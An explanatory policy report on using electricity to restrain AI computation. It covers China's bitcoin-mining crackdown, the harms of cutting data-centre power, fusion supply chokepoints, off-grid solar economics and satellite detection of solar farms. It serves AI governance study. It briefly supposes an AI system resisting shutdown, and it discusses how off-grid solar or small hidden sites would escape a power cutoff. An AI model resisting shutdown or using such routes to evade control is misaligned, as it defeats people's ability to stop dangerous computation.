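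Air permits apply to equipment that is already in place, although they can come late. xAI had applied for a permit but not yet received it when photographs showed 35 turbines at Colossus in Memphis, and the county didn't grant it until July 2025. Under Texas law, an ERCOT order to start backup generators doesn't authorise anyone to break emissions limits. Air permits are poorly suited to restraining AI, however, because the agency may consider only pollution. An owner can satisfy the agency by installing cleaner turbines without doing any less computing, and off-grid solar power would need neither an air permit nor gas.

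### When governments cut off the miners

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing to a real test of policing computation through electricity. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds a solution earns new bitcoins. Electricity is their main running cost. In spring 2021, nearly half of Bitcoin mining took place in China.

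The Chinese government announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining in May 2021. Provinces with many mines ordered them to close, and authorities in Sichuan told power companies to stop supplying them. A national ban followed in September. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of the world's bitcoin mining from the internet addresses of miners in large mining groups. The newer figure comes from Hashrate Index, a mining data service.

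| Date | China's share of world bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | About 75% |
| April 2021, just before the crackdown | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| October 2025 | About 14% |

The figure of zero for mining in China is almost certainly wrong, because it's hard to believe that more than a fifth of the world's mining capacity appeared there within a month. Miners can disguise their location by routing their connection through another country, and the Cambridge researchers thought that many had done so and later stopped.

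Yet the closures were real at first. The bitcoin network's total computing power, which anyone can estimate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, fell by about half between May and early July 2021. That is roughly the drop we would expect if nearly all the Chinese machines stopped. The government was therefore able to switch off gigawatts of computing within weeks, but it couldn't keep it all off. Bitcoin mining grew nearly sevenfold worldwide between April 2021 and October 2025, so China's 14% share was about twice as much computing as it had before the ban.

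Many machines also moved abroad. By August 2021 the Cambridge estimates put Kazakhstan's share of world mining at 18%, and the extra demand contributed to power shortages there. In late January 2022, the national grid operator cut off the country's registered miners for about a week. They were easy to find because they had registered. Shortly before, the energy ministry had estimated that unregistered miners, some of them in homes and factories, used up to 1,200 megawatts, twice as much as the registered ones. The authorities had to search for those mines in order to close them.

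Mining is a pessimistic test for AI because it is easier to spread out than training. A mining machine draws around 3 kilowatts, works alone and sends very little data, so an owner can spread thousands of them over barns and apartments. Training a leading AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which is much easier on a few large sites. Running a finished model is more like mining. One server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts in normal operation, according to ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, and it can run many models on its own. The Chinese experience is therefore a better guide to a ban on using a model that people already have than to a ban on training a new one.

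In other respects, AI would be harder to police. Outsiders can estimate the total amount of mining from public data, so they could see that half the network had shut down, but no public signal shows how much AI training is going on. High electricity prices also discourage miners far more than AI companies. Hydro-Québec charges new mining projects 18.078 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a year's electricity for each H100 in an eight-chip server would cost about 2,000 Canadian dollars before cooling, which is small compared with the chip's original price of roughly 30,000 US dollars. China also had reasons to want mining gone, whereas most governments are competing to attract AI companies.

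### Who else loses power

Cutting power to a data centre can harm people who have nothing to do with AI. Data centres process bank payments and hold government records, and at colocation sites, many organisations rent space in the same building. When a fire shut down a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025, more than 600 public systems went offline, including postal banking and identity services, and many took weeks to return. A deliberate power cut wouldn't destroy the machines as the fire did, but hospitals or banks that relied on them could still lose service without warning.

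The harm from cutting a site's power depends largely on what the site does. Its owner can usually pause a training run and resume it later from a saved copy, whereas a hospital that uses a model to read scans needs it immediately. Proponents of energy controls therefore want operators to classify their workloads in advance, so that an authority knows which circuits it can switch off and what else would stop. This would be fairly easy at a site that only trains models and much harder at a cloud data centre, where the operator may not know what its customers run. An owner could also put a hospital's records beside a risky project to make officials reluctant to cut the building's power. Rules could discourage this by requiring the largest training runs to have their own buildings or at least their own power circuits.

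Because of these harms, an authority would do better to order the operator to stop a particular computation first, and disconnect the site only if it refused. This gives the operator time to save its work and move essential services, and it preserves evidence that a sudden cut might destroy. But the warning also gives a dishonest owner time to copy the model to another site. If an AI system were resisting shutdown, the authority might have to accept the harm and cut both the grid supply and the backup generators at once.

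Governments could also misuse their ability to disconnect sites. A ruling party might cut off a company that hosts an opposition newspaper, or threaten a foreign firm to help a domestic competitor. If sites had to report their customers, governments could use the reports for surveillance. In January 2022, a few weeks before its grid operator cut off the miners, Kazakhstan's government shut down the internet during mass protests. A similar government could plausibly use a switch for data centres in the same way.

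Proponents suggest safeguards including published conditions for an order, a minimum standard of evidence, time limits, records of every use and an independent review afterwards. They would also have a specialised AI or security agency judge the danger, since grid operators lack the expertise. Existing electricity law provides some protection too, because the objection that PJM's plan might be discriminatory and the Irish duty to give objective reasons both make it harder to single out one customer. The same constraints would hinder a legitimate safety order, so a legislature would have to write an exception narrow enough that officials couldn't use it against whoever they liked.

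Emergency shutdown orders would need short time limits. At least every five years, Texas must review open-ended conditions on customers that share a site with a power plant. That interval is reasonable for a grid agreement but far too long for a shutdown. An order that expired after a few days unless a court renewed it would limit the damage from a mistake or abuse. To get a renewal, the agency would have to show the court what the site had been computing, which a record of its electricity use could not prove.

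## Is electricity generation concentrated, and would fusion keep it so?

An authority can more easily cut a project's power if it comes from a few large plants that the project doesn't own. Large coal, gas, hydroelectric and nuclear plants still generate most of the world's electricity, although solar and wind farms are taking a growing share. If engineers can make fusion plants work, they would probably be large too, so a switch to fusion might keep much of the supply in a limited number of places.

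### Large plants and few owners

The World Resources Institute's *Global Power Plant Database* (2021) lists about 35,000 plants of widely varying size in 167 countries. In World Power Plants' *Fuel Types*, a similar list with totals by fuel, the average coal plant has about 35 times the capacity of the average solar plant.

| Fuel | Plants | Total capacity | Average plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2,793 | 2,459 GW | 880 MW |
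| Gas | 5,134 | 2,412 GW | 470 MW |
| Hydroelectric | 8,493 | 1,547 GW | 182 MW |
| Wind | 5,714 | 346 GW | 61 MW |
| Solar | 11,021 | 273 GW | 25 MW |

These totals are only a rough guide. The same list has 945 gigawatts of nuclear plants, more than twice what operates today, so it must include some that have closed or have not been built. It also has far too little solar power. The world now has well over 2,000 gigawatts of solar panels, but many are on roofs, and lists of power plants leave those out.

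Judging by these averages, probably 1,000 to 2,000 plants exceed a gigawatt, and they hold perhaps a third to a half of all generating capacity. An intelligence agency could watch that many sites. But the smaller plants together have thousands of gigawatts, more than a hundred times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres, so a project could get all the power it needs from them.

Large plants don't always have few owners, and small ones don't always have many:

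| | Few owners | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| Large plants | France, where one state-owned company runs every nuclear reactor | Texas, where many companies own large gas plants |
| Small plants | A company that leases solar panels to hundreds of thousands of homes | Households that own their panels |

A large plant is easy to observe, whoever owns it, but a government's ability to control the supply depends more on how many owners there are. The French government could give an order to one company, whereas in Texas a customer refused by one generating company could buy from another.

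China and the United States together generate nearly half of the world's electricity, but neither can use this to restrain the other, because only a few per cent of electricity crosses a border. Concentrated generation therefore gives a government power over projects on its own territory but gives foreigners almost none. If the government owns the project, nobody else can deny it electricity.

### How fusion works

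Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, whereas today's nuclear plants use fission, which splits heavy ones. Most fusion designs use deuterium and tritium, forms of hydrogen with one and two neutrons respectively.

deuterium + tritium → helium-4 (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a tiny amount of energy, but a kilogram of this fuel would release as much heat as more than 10,000 tonnes of coal. The nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, so engineers have to heat the fuel to over 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. Some designs hold the plasma with magnets, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

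Seawater contains plenty of deuterium. Tritium hardly exists in nature, because half of any stock decays within 12.3 years. A plant therefore has to breed its own by surrounding the plasma with a blanket that contains lithium:

neutron + lithium-6 → tritium + helium-4

Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium atom and releases one neutron, which can make at most one replacement tritium atom. Some neutrons are always lost, so designers add lead or beryllium, whose atoms can release two neutrons when a fast one hits them. No one has yet shown that a full-sized blanket can breed enough tritium to keep a plant running.

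Most fusion designs are large for two reasons. A plasma produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface, so a bigger one stays hot more easily. The layers around the plasma also have to be thick, even if the plasma is small. In *Proliferation Risks of Magnetic Fusion Energy*, Glaser and Goldston modelled a plant with about 1.8 metres of blanket, shielding and vacuum vessel between the outer edge of the plasma and the magnets. Stronger magnets allow smaller machines, since doubling the magnetic field can give sixteen times as much power from the same volume, but such magnets are hard to make.

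All this takes a long time to build. ITER, an international tokamak in France, has been under construction since 2010, and under the schedule its managers adopted in 2024, research won't begin until 2034.

### Where the projects stand

Only the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, has released more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). Its lasers draw about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as they deliver to the fuel. No fusion machine has come close to producing more electricity than it uses.

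The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a tokamak near Boston. Its chief executive called SPARC "about 80% complete" in August, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026). Fusion Energy Base expects construction to finish in early to mid 2027, and in January the company planned to produce a first plasma in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). SPARC won't generate electricity, but the company's first power plant, ARC, is supposed to deliver 400 megawatts in Virginia from the early 2030s. Google and the Italian energy company Eni have agreed to buy more than half of ARC's output, according to the Greater Richmond Partnership.

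Helion, also American, promised to be much faster but has since scaled back its promises. It agreed to supply Microsoft from Orion, a plant of at least 50 megawatts in Washington State. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company had dropped a forecast of electricity by 2028 from its website and now promises only unspecified "initial operations" that year. Full power won't come before 2029 or 2030. Helion has also stopped saying that its current prototype will produce net electricity, a goal it once set for 2024.

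Two physicists have raised deeper doubts about Helion's design, which fuses deuterium with helium-3 and recovers electricity directly through its magnets, without a steam turbine. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like the prototype probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. The design also requires the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably can't. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than critics assume, and before the nuclei cool. Until the company publishes better results, its dates deserve little weight.

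China is building a tokamak called BEST in Hefei. As of 2025, its builders planned to finish it in 2027 and demonstrate some electricity generation around 2030. A larger demonstration plant would come later.

Investors have put $14.2 billion into fusion companies since 2021 (Marshall, 2026, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*), but the technology remains unproven at commercial scale. Anyone planning restraints for the next ten years should probably assume that fusion will supply very little of the world's power.

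### What suppliers could withhold

If fusion works, tritium supply would be the tightest constraint at first. The plant that Glaser and Goldston modelled has a fusion power of about 2.7 gigawatts, enough for roughly a gigawatt of electricity, and would burn about 400 grams of tritium a day. The world's civilian stock, mostly from Canadian heavy-water reactors, is only a few tens of kilograms, so whoever holds it would have some say over who can start the first plants.

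Later plants would get their starting tritium from the surplus that earlier ones breed. Glaser and Goldston allow a surplus of 1 to 2%, or 1.5 to 3 kilograms per plant per year. If a new plant needs 5 kilograms to start, the number of plants could double every 14 to 28 months. Better breeding blankets could shorten that, and an owner could in principle start a plant on deuterium alone and slowly build up tritium. But for a while, the owners of existing plants could slow down a newcomer by refusing to sell it tritium.

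Lithium could be a second chokepoint. The modelled plant contains 10,000 tonnes of a lead-lithium alloy, including about 60 tonnes of lithium, 90% of which must be lithium-6. Natural lithium is less than 8% lithium-6, and few countries can enrich it on that scale. But some other blankets need much less enrichment. *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* (Glaser, Goldston and Huber, 2025) found that 20% was enough for a molten-salt blanket.

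The best fusion magnets require superconducting tape that few companies make. In September, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced its largest tape order yet, from the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura. Commonwealth has also agreed to supply magnets to another fusion company, Realta Fusion. The Japanese and American governments could restrict such sales, but Chinese companies also make the tape, so China could continue without them. Laser fusion would depend on different suppliers, which makes it hard for any one company or country to hold back the whole industry.

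None of these measures would quickly stop a plant that is already running. The modelled plant would use about 100 kilograms of deuterium and 300 kilograms of lithium-6 a year, so one lorry could carry several decades' supply. A computing site with its own fusion plant would therefore be harder to cut off than one with gas turbines, which need a constant supply through a pipeline.

Outsiders could still disable a fusion plant by force. Glaser and Goldston point out that it can't run without its magnet power supply, refrigeration equipment and cooling system. These stand well away from the reactor, and losing them would stop the plant immediately with little risk of contamination. Glaser and Goldston had in mind a country that had expelled inspectors to make nuclear weapons. Bombing another country's cooling towers to stop a computation could start a war, which is a serious drawback for a form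 of restraint that was supposed to make a world government unnecessary.

A fusion plant would be easy to find. Glaser and Goldston see no credible risk that anyone could secretly build and operate one of around a gigawatt. They conclude the same about a compact research machine producing less than 2 megawatts of fusion power, because it would draw about 40 megawatts from the grid and need conspicuous buildings for cooling and power conversion. Inspectors could also detect traces of escaped tritium tens of kilometres away.

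### Licences and inspections

A fusion plant in the United States needs a different kind of licence from a fission reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided in 2023 to regulate fusion under its rules for byproduct material, which also cover radioactive sources in hospitals and industry. World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026) explains that the NRC did so because fusion plants don't use the uranium or plutonium that would legally make them reactors. The NRC proposed detailed rules in February in its *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), and the Clean Air Task Force doesn't expect the final version until 2027.

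The NRC's proposed fusion rule focuses on tritium and other radioactive materials rather than the machine (Orrick, *NRC Proposed Fusion Rule Further Clarifies Path for Commercial Deployment*, 2026). A regulator could refuse a licence because of radiation, leaks or waste, but would have no grounds to ask what the electricity was for.

Individual states will also do most of the licensing, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Fusion Framework*. Washington State has already given Helion licences for Orion's radioactive materials and air emissions, according to Nuclear News' *Helion secures new licenses from Washington* (2026). Tennessee set up its own fusion rules in June and had issued Type One Energy a commercial licence by early September, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026). If one state were strict, a company could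 probably find another that wanted the investment.

International inspectors have even less authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert uranium, plutonium or thorium to weapons, and a fusion plant normally contains none of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't control tritium either. In 2022, Goldston was still calling for legal frameworks to cover fusion plants and tritium.

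Governments have good reason to create these frameworks because neutrons from fusion can turn uranium into plutonium. Goldston and Glaser conclude in *Safeguard Requirements for Fusion Power Plants* that fusion would be highly attractive for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons only if its plants were inspected. The inspections should be simpler than at a fission plant, where inspectors must account for tonnes of legitimate nuclear material. Any uranium at a fusion plant would be suspicious, and Glaser and Goldston calculate that a gamma-ray detector could find it within minutes in a sample of liquid metal from the blanket.

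Glaser, Goldston and Huber propose a further check that doesn't require samples. Fission gives off antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. In their simulation, a one-tonne detector 25 metres from the plasma could reveal secret production of about one bomb's worth of plutonium in a month. They have not tested this at a fusion plant because none exists.

Such a detector would show whether a plant was making plutonium, but not who was using its electricity. Still, a treaty that sent inspectors to check for plutonium could also let them read the plant's meters. Adding a meter later would be much easier if fusion companies had already accepted inspections while the industry was young.

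### Smaller plants and more builders

Fusion power may not be concentrated in a few large plants. Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants to deploy "thousands" of plants, according to Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026). Supplying a terawatt would take 2,500 plants of 400 megawatts each, about as many as the world now has coal plants. Outsiders could find them all, but many companies and governments would own them, and each owner could power its own projects. The knowledge needed to build more would also spread. ITER's members already include China, India, Russia, the United States and the European Union.

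A 50-megawatt plant like Orion would produce enough power for a single computing site with around 50,000 H100s. Helion's fuel would also avoid the need to breed tritium from lithium. If the design worked, it would remove several of the chokepoints, although a site of that size would still be visible from above.

Small fission reactors could spread supply in the same way. Small modular reactors are usually defined as those producing up to 300 megawatts, and some designs produce less than 10. The American government wants to speed up their deployment. A new final rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, lets companies use earlier government approvals of demonstration reactors when they apply for commercial licences.

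Fission has one advantage for restraint because reactors of any size need enriched uranium, which few countries sell and inspectors already track. A supplier could eventually stop a reactor by refusing to deliver more fuel, but most reactors run for a year or two between deliveries, and some small designs could run for ten or more. A determined government might also enrich its own uranium. Glaser and Goldston describe undeclared centrifuge plants as extremely difficult to detect, because even one that could make enough uranium for a weapon each year might draw less than 500 kilowatts.

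### Would cheap fusion replace solar power?

Binder prefers solar power to fission and fusion because large plants take a long time to build. The formula for delays, g = r × e^(−gT), shows how much the construction time T matters if r is one divided by the energy payback time. The table compares fusion plants with energy payback times of 30 days and three days of operation. Both figures are assumptions, since nobody knows the payback time of a commercial fusion plant.

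| Construction time | Doubling time if payback takes 30 days | Doubling time if payback takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14 months | 9 months |
| 1 year | 4.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 25 days |

China takes about five years to build a large fission plant. If a fusion plant took as long, reducing the energy needed to build it to a tenth would cut the doubling time only from 14 months to 9. Building the plant in three months, without that energy saving, would cut the doubling time to two months. The calculation somewhat exaggerates the effect of delays because it assumes all the energy is spent on the first day, but faster construction would still matter more if this were corrected.

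Robots might eventually build fusion plants in months, especially if factories made them in standard modules. Even then, a lack of tritium might delay deuterium-tritium plants. The most favourable case in the table is also no faster than Binder's sixteen-day doubling for solar film, so an owner who wanted power quickly would probably still choose solar.

Cheap fusion would appeal more to an owner who could wait a few years and wanted steady power in one place, such as a computing site in a cloudy country with little spare land. It could also become important after the fastest growth ended, although the waste-heat limit would then constrain it more than solar. In either case, controls on fusion plants would restrain a project only if its owner couldn't buy enough solar panels and batteries instead.

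## Do solar panels and batteries remove the point of control?

Solar panels and batteries mostly remove the point of control once a computing site has them, because no outsider can cut off sunlight. A gigawatt site would still cover about as much land as the city of Paris, which satellites can see, and its owner would first have to buy millions of panels, most of which come from China. Outsiders could therefore watch such a project grow and perhaps slow it, but they could not shut off its power once it had its equipment. The panels for a 100-kilowatt site would fit on a big warehouse roof and look like thousands of other rooftop installations.

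### A data centre with only a fibre link

Casey Handmer, a physicist whose company wants to make fuel from solar power, argues that large data centres should leave the grid. In *China is killing the US on energy*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel, he described fields of panels in an empty part of Texas with batteries and computers in the middle. The site's only outside connection would be an optical fibre, and Handmer thinks a microwave or laser link might do instead.

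For each megawatt of computing, he would install 10 megawatts of panels and 24 megawatt-hours of batteries, enough to run for a day without sun. A panel in Texas averages about a quarter of its peak output, so 4 megawatts of panels would be enough if every day were the same. The other 6 are for dark weeks in winter. He expects this to keep the site powered 99.99% of the time, or all but about an hour a year.

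Patel objected that the companies spending the money choose gas. Handmer replied that gas suits them while they can get turbines, but that buyers have already claimed nearly all the turbines due before about 2030. Panels are much easier to make. By his figures, their price falls 43% each time the total number ever made doubles, although the average since the 1970s is closer to 25%. Owners can also buy any number of panels, because each one produces around half a kilowatt in full sun and the same design works with twenty panels or twenty million.

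The fact that solar panels need no fuel matters more for restraint than their price. When the Strait of Hormuz closed in early 2026, the world's renewable power plants were "a vital buffer", according to Dardour and Zamora (2026), because they needed no fuel deliveries. For the same reason, a government could not use a fuel cutoff to stop a computing site that had its own panels.

Handmer's forecast is more speculative than his engineering. He expected most data centres breaking ground in 2027 to run mainly on solar power. But in mid-2025 nobody had built a large off-grid solar site of this kind, according to North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, which favours the idea. Fierce Network describes a small one, which the computing company Crusoe set up with a battery recycler and a solar firm.

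The closest full-scale project to Handmer's plan is under construction in Abu Dhabi. Its 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries are supposed to deliver a steady gigawatt, perhaps as soon as 2027. The trade publication PV Tech puts the total investment at $6.1 billion. But the plant will feed the public grid. Modern Power Systems reports that a state-owned utility has agreed to buy the electricity for 30 years, and that some of it will go to a local data centre. The government could cut off that data centre as easily as if the power came from gas. Solar power removes the point of control only when the owner of the computers also owns the panels and batteries.

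### What steady solar power costs

Batteries used to make this kind of supply very expensive. By 2025 the installed cost of a large four-hour battery had fallen to about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, 95% less than in 2010 and nearly 30% less than a year earlier, according to Dardour and Zamora.

Getting through the night on solar power is now fairly cheap, and most of the remaining difficulty comes from cloudy weather. The energy research group Ember calculates in *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) that 6 gigawatts of panels and 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries would meet 99% of a constant one-gigawatt demand over a year in Muscat, 97% in Las Vegas and 62% in Birmingham. Electricity from the Las Vegas system would cost $104 per megawatt-hour. Later that year Ember estimated that storing electricity costs $65 per megawatt-hour, according to pv magazine's *Analysis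 finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025). If half of a plant's output passes through the batteries, that adds about $33 to the average cost of a megawatt-hour.

In *24/7 Renewables*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) modelled solar plants around the world hour by hour. They found that a plant in Las Vegas can meet about 86% of a constant demand by adding only batteries before the cost rises steeply. Beyond that point, each additional battery sits idle except in the worst weeks of the year. Extra panels are better value because they generate some power even under cloud. To reach 95%, a 100-megawatt plant would need 592 megawatt-hours of batteries and 62 megawatts of additional panels, which together raise the cost of its electricity from about $43 to $113 per megawatt-hour.

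A third estimate comes from the payment company Stripe, the software firm Paces and the developer Scale Microgrids. They studied off-grid sites in the United States that use gas generators whenever the panels and batteries run short. Two of the researchers told Heatmap that a mostly solar site would cost moderately more than the $86 per megawatt-hour of a site that ran entirely on large gas turbines.

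| Estimate | Place | Share of the year's electricity from solar | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids, via Heatmap | United States, off-grid | 44%, the rest from gas | $93 |
| The same | United States, off-grid | 90%, the rest from gas | $109 |
| Ember | Las Vegas | 97% | $104 |
| Dardour and colleagues | Las Vegas | 95% | $113 |
| Dardour and colleagues | Sunny sites outside the United States | 95% | Mostly $54 to $82 |
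| Dardour and colleagues | Cheapest site in China | 99% | $46 |

The international estimates use a single representative year of weather, so solar could perform worse than they suggest in an unusually cloudy winter. S&P Global (2026) is much less favourable to solar, estimating that in Texas solar with batteries costs $130 per megawatt-hour before tax credits, against $61 for an efficient gas plant. Much of the disagreement is about the cost of gas power, which Dardour and colleagues put at $102 for new plants in the United States.

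Even if S&P Global is right, the difference would hardly deter an AI company. At an extra $69 per megawatt-hour, solar power for a one-gigawatt site would cost about $600 million more each year. Handmer and Patel guess that the chips for 5 gigawatts cost around $250 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. If the chips last five years, that is $10 billion a year, and solar would add about 6% to it. A tax on panels would not stop the company either. Handmer says they would still be a bargain with a 200% tariff.

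### Back-up fuel

Most designs keep generators for the worst weeks, so an authority could still block their fuel. Blocking fuel becomes less useful as the share of solar rises. A 100-megawatt site that got 90% of its electricity from the sun would need about 88 gigawatt-hours a year from generators. Diesel generators would burn 22 million litres a year to supply that, or two road tankers a day instead of the twenty needed without solar. At 99% solar, the site would use 2.2 million litres a year, which a single tank at an ordinary fuel depot could hold.

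The owner could also do without fuel and accept the lost time. Zeke Hausfather, who co-wrote the Stripe study, told Heatmap that running a data centre only 90% of the time is probably "a little too heretical" for anyone today. Companies that compete for customers have good reason to avoid this. But an owner who was breaking an agreement to pause, and whose rivals had stopped, could accept a project that took 11% longer.

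### How much land a project needs

Solar power is thinly spread, so a big project that runs on it needs a lot of land. Suppose a solar farm with batteries delivers a steady 10 watts per square metre of land, counting the gaps between the panels. A gigawatt then needs 100 square kilometres, ten megawatts needs one square kilometre, and 100 kilowatts needs one hectare (100 metres by 100 metres).

Real solar farms suggest that 10 watts per square metre is about right. The Abu Dhabi project covers 90 square kilometres, according to pv magazine (2025), so it should deliver 11 watts per square metre. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, measured more than 90% of the large solar plants built in the United States through 2019. The newest plants had 0.87 megawatts of panels per hectare if the panels were fixed and 0.59 if they turned to follow the sun, because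 moving panels need more space to avoid shading each other. At those densities, Ember's 6 gigawatts of panels would take up 69 square kilometres if fixed and 102 if they followed the sun.

Handmer's estimate is much lower. He allows 10 acres for each megawatt of computing, or 50,000 acres (about 200 square kilometres) for 5 gigawatts. This means fitting a megawatt of panels on every acre, nearly three times the density of the fixed arrays that Bolinger and Bolinger measured. At the 25% efficiency he assumes, the panels would have to cover the ground with no gaps. At the measured density, his site would need about 575 square kilometres.

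Some companies are trying to pack panels more tightly. The solar firm Erthos lays them flat on the ground and says it needs less than 2.5 acres (about one hectare) per megawatt, according to Canary Media's *A 100MW solar farm in Texas*. The table is based on an assumed 6 megawatts of panels per megawatt of steady power for every arrangement except Handmer's, which needs 10.

| Arrangement | Steady output per square metre | Land for 1 GW | Land for 10 MW | Land for 100 kW |
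|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 watts | 100 km² | 1 km² | 1 hectare |
| Panels flat on the ground | 17 watts | 60 km² | 0.6 km² | 0.6 hectares |
| Handmer's site, with no gaps | 25 watts | 40 km² | 0.4 km² | 0.4 hectares |

Binder's short-lived solar film would do about as well as Handmer's site, after losses in storage and transmission. So denser arrays might shrink a gigawatt project by a bit more than half, but it would still be far too big to hide. Better chips and algorithms make a much larger difference. If they kept improving 4.2-fold a year, a computation that needs 10 square kilometres of panels today would need a hectare in under five years.

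The land also gives governments a say before construction starts. Handmer complains that a solar farm on private desert can trigger a four-year federal environmental review, which shows that a state can hold up a solar project on its own territory when the law lets it. The Stripe study predicts few such delays in West Texas, where 95% of the land is private, and says a developer there could go from a plan to a working site in 12 to 18 months.

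### Finding solar farms from above

Solar panels are easy to recognise in satellite photographs because they form regular rows of dark rectangles. In 2021 a team led by Lucas Kruitwagen at Oxford published a map of the world's non-residential solar installations. Their program searched images of nearly the whole inhabited world and found 68,661 sites, more than five times as many as earlier lists contained. It detected about nine in ten of the installations in a test set and was least reliable on the smallest.

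This is because the free European images that the team used have pixels 10 metres across. A 100-square-kilometre solar farm fills a million of these pixels and a one-hectare array fills a hundred, but the panels on a house cover less than one. Sharper images can show home panels too. DeepSolar, a program from Stanford University, counted 1.47 million solar installations in the United States from aerial photographs and recognised nearly nine in ten of the home systems in its tests. However, its photographs came from a mapping service, and such photographs can be years old.

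Bolinger and Bolinger's survey is weaker evidence about whether a search can find unlisted solar farms, because they started from a list of known plants and drew outlines around them. It does show that outsiders can measure a solar farm well enough to estimate its output.

A solar farm is much easier to find than a data centre of the same power. At 10 megawatts, the panels would cover about 500 times as much land as the building that holds the computers. Free satellite images cover most places every few days, and Dardour and colleagues say that a solar plant with batteries usually takes one to two years to build, so inspectors would probably learn of a gigawatt project many months before it was ready.

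Analysts would find it harder to tell what the electricity was for. Being off the grid is a clue, because a solar farm with large batteries and no power line leading away must be using its electricity on site. Analysts could list such sites and look for cooling equipment in the middle of each. A careful owner might connect to the grid so that the site looked like any other solar farm, but the grid operator would then have a meter and a switch there.

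This reasoning fails at 100 kilowatts. The hectare of panels needed is smaller than many warehouse roofs. Solar roofs of that size are so common that nobody could inspect them all, and an inspector would learn almost nothing from seeing one.

### Pakistan and Ukraine

Pakistan shows how quickly customers can leave a grid. Electricity prices there more than doubled in a few years, partly because the government had promised to pay power companies for their plants whether or not anyone used the output. Households, farms and factories responded by buying cheap Chinese solar panels. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, compared with a grid capacity of around 46 gigawatts. Once installed, those panels would generate perhaps 3 gigawatts on average, a fifth of what the grid supplies.

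Electricity generation for the grid fell by about a tenth between the year to June 2022 and the year to June 2024. A weak economy and high prices explain some of the fall, so solar can't account for all of it.

The authorities also lost track of much of the new supply. By the end of 2024, owners who sold surplus electricity to the grid had registered only about 4 gigawatts of panels. Chinese export records gave researchers a much better estimate of the total. Pakistan has since put a 10% tax on imported panels and moved to pay less for surplus power, which makes solar less profitable but doesn't switch off any panels. Many owners still depend on the grid at night, so the grid companies have some leverage over them until they buy batteries.

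Ukrainians turned to small generators because Russia was bombing their large power plants. Attacks in the spring of 2024 took out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what the country needs at its winter peak. Ukrainians had already imported more than half a million generators in 2022. They installed roughly 0.8 gigawatts of solar in 2024 and 1.5 in 2025, much of it on the roofs and land of businesses, hospitals and homes. In 2025 the energy company DTEK opened 200 megawatts of batteries across six sites, which makes them harder to destroy in one attack.

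The panels from those two years produce only about 0.3 gigawatts on average, a small fraction of what the attacks knocked out, and Kyiv still had long blackouts in the winter of 2025–26. Small systems kept water pumps and operating theatres running but could not replace the supply to heavy industry. However, a large army with thousands of missiles and drones could not deny a hospital its few hundred kilowatts, which is about what a few hundred H100s need.

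A gigawatt solar site would be less able to survive an attack, because its computers and batteries would sit close together even though its panels would be spread over a huge area. In Handmer's design, everything except the panels takes up less than 1% of the land. An attacker could ignore the panels and bomb the computers, which would also work against a site with any other source of power.

### Who makes the equipment

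The best remaining chokepoint is in the factories that make the panels and batteries. To make solar panels, manufacturers cast purified silicon into blocks, slice the blocks into thin wafers, turn the wafers into cells and assemble the cells into panels. China makes more than 90% of the world's purified silicon, wafers and cells, and over 80% of its panels. It also makes more than three-quarters of all lithium-ion battery cells, including nearly all of the iron-phosphate cells that most large storage projects use.

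The Abu Dhabi project depends heavily on these factories. According to TaiyangNews' *Masdar Secures $5.1 Billion For 24/7 Solar-BESS Project*, Sungrow and BYD will supply the batteries, and the preferred suppliers also included JA, JinkoSolar and CATL. All five companies are Chinese. If the Chinese government had forbidden those sales, the builders would have struggled to find 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries elsewhere at a similar price.

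In October 2025 China announced export restrictions on some advanced batteries, battery materials and the machines that make them, then suspended the restrictions a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States. Patel suggested to Handmer that China could answer American controls on chips by withholding panels and batteries. Handmer thought that cutting off trade would hurt China more than the United States, because China depends on selling to Americans and, in his view, can hardly make advanced chips.

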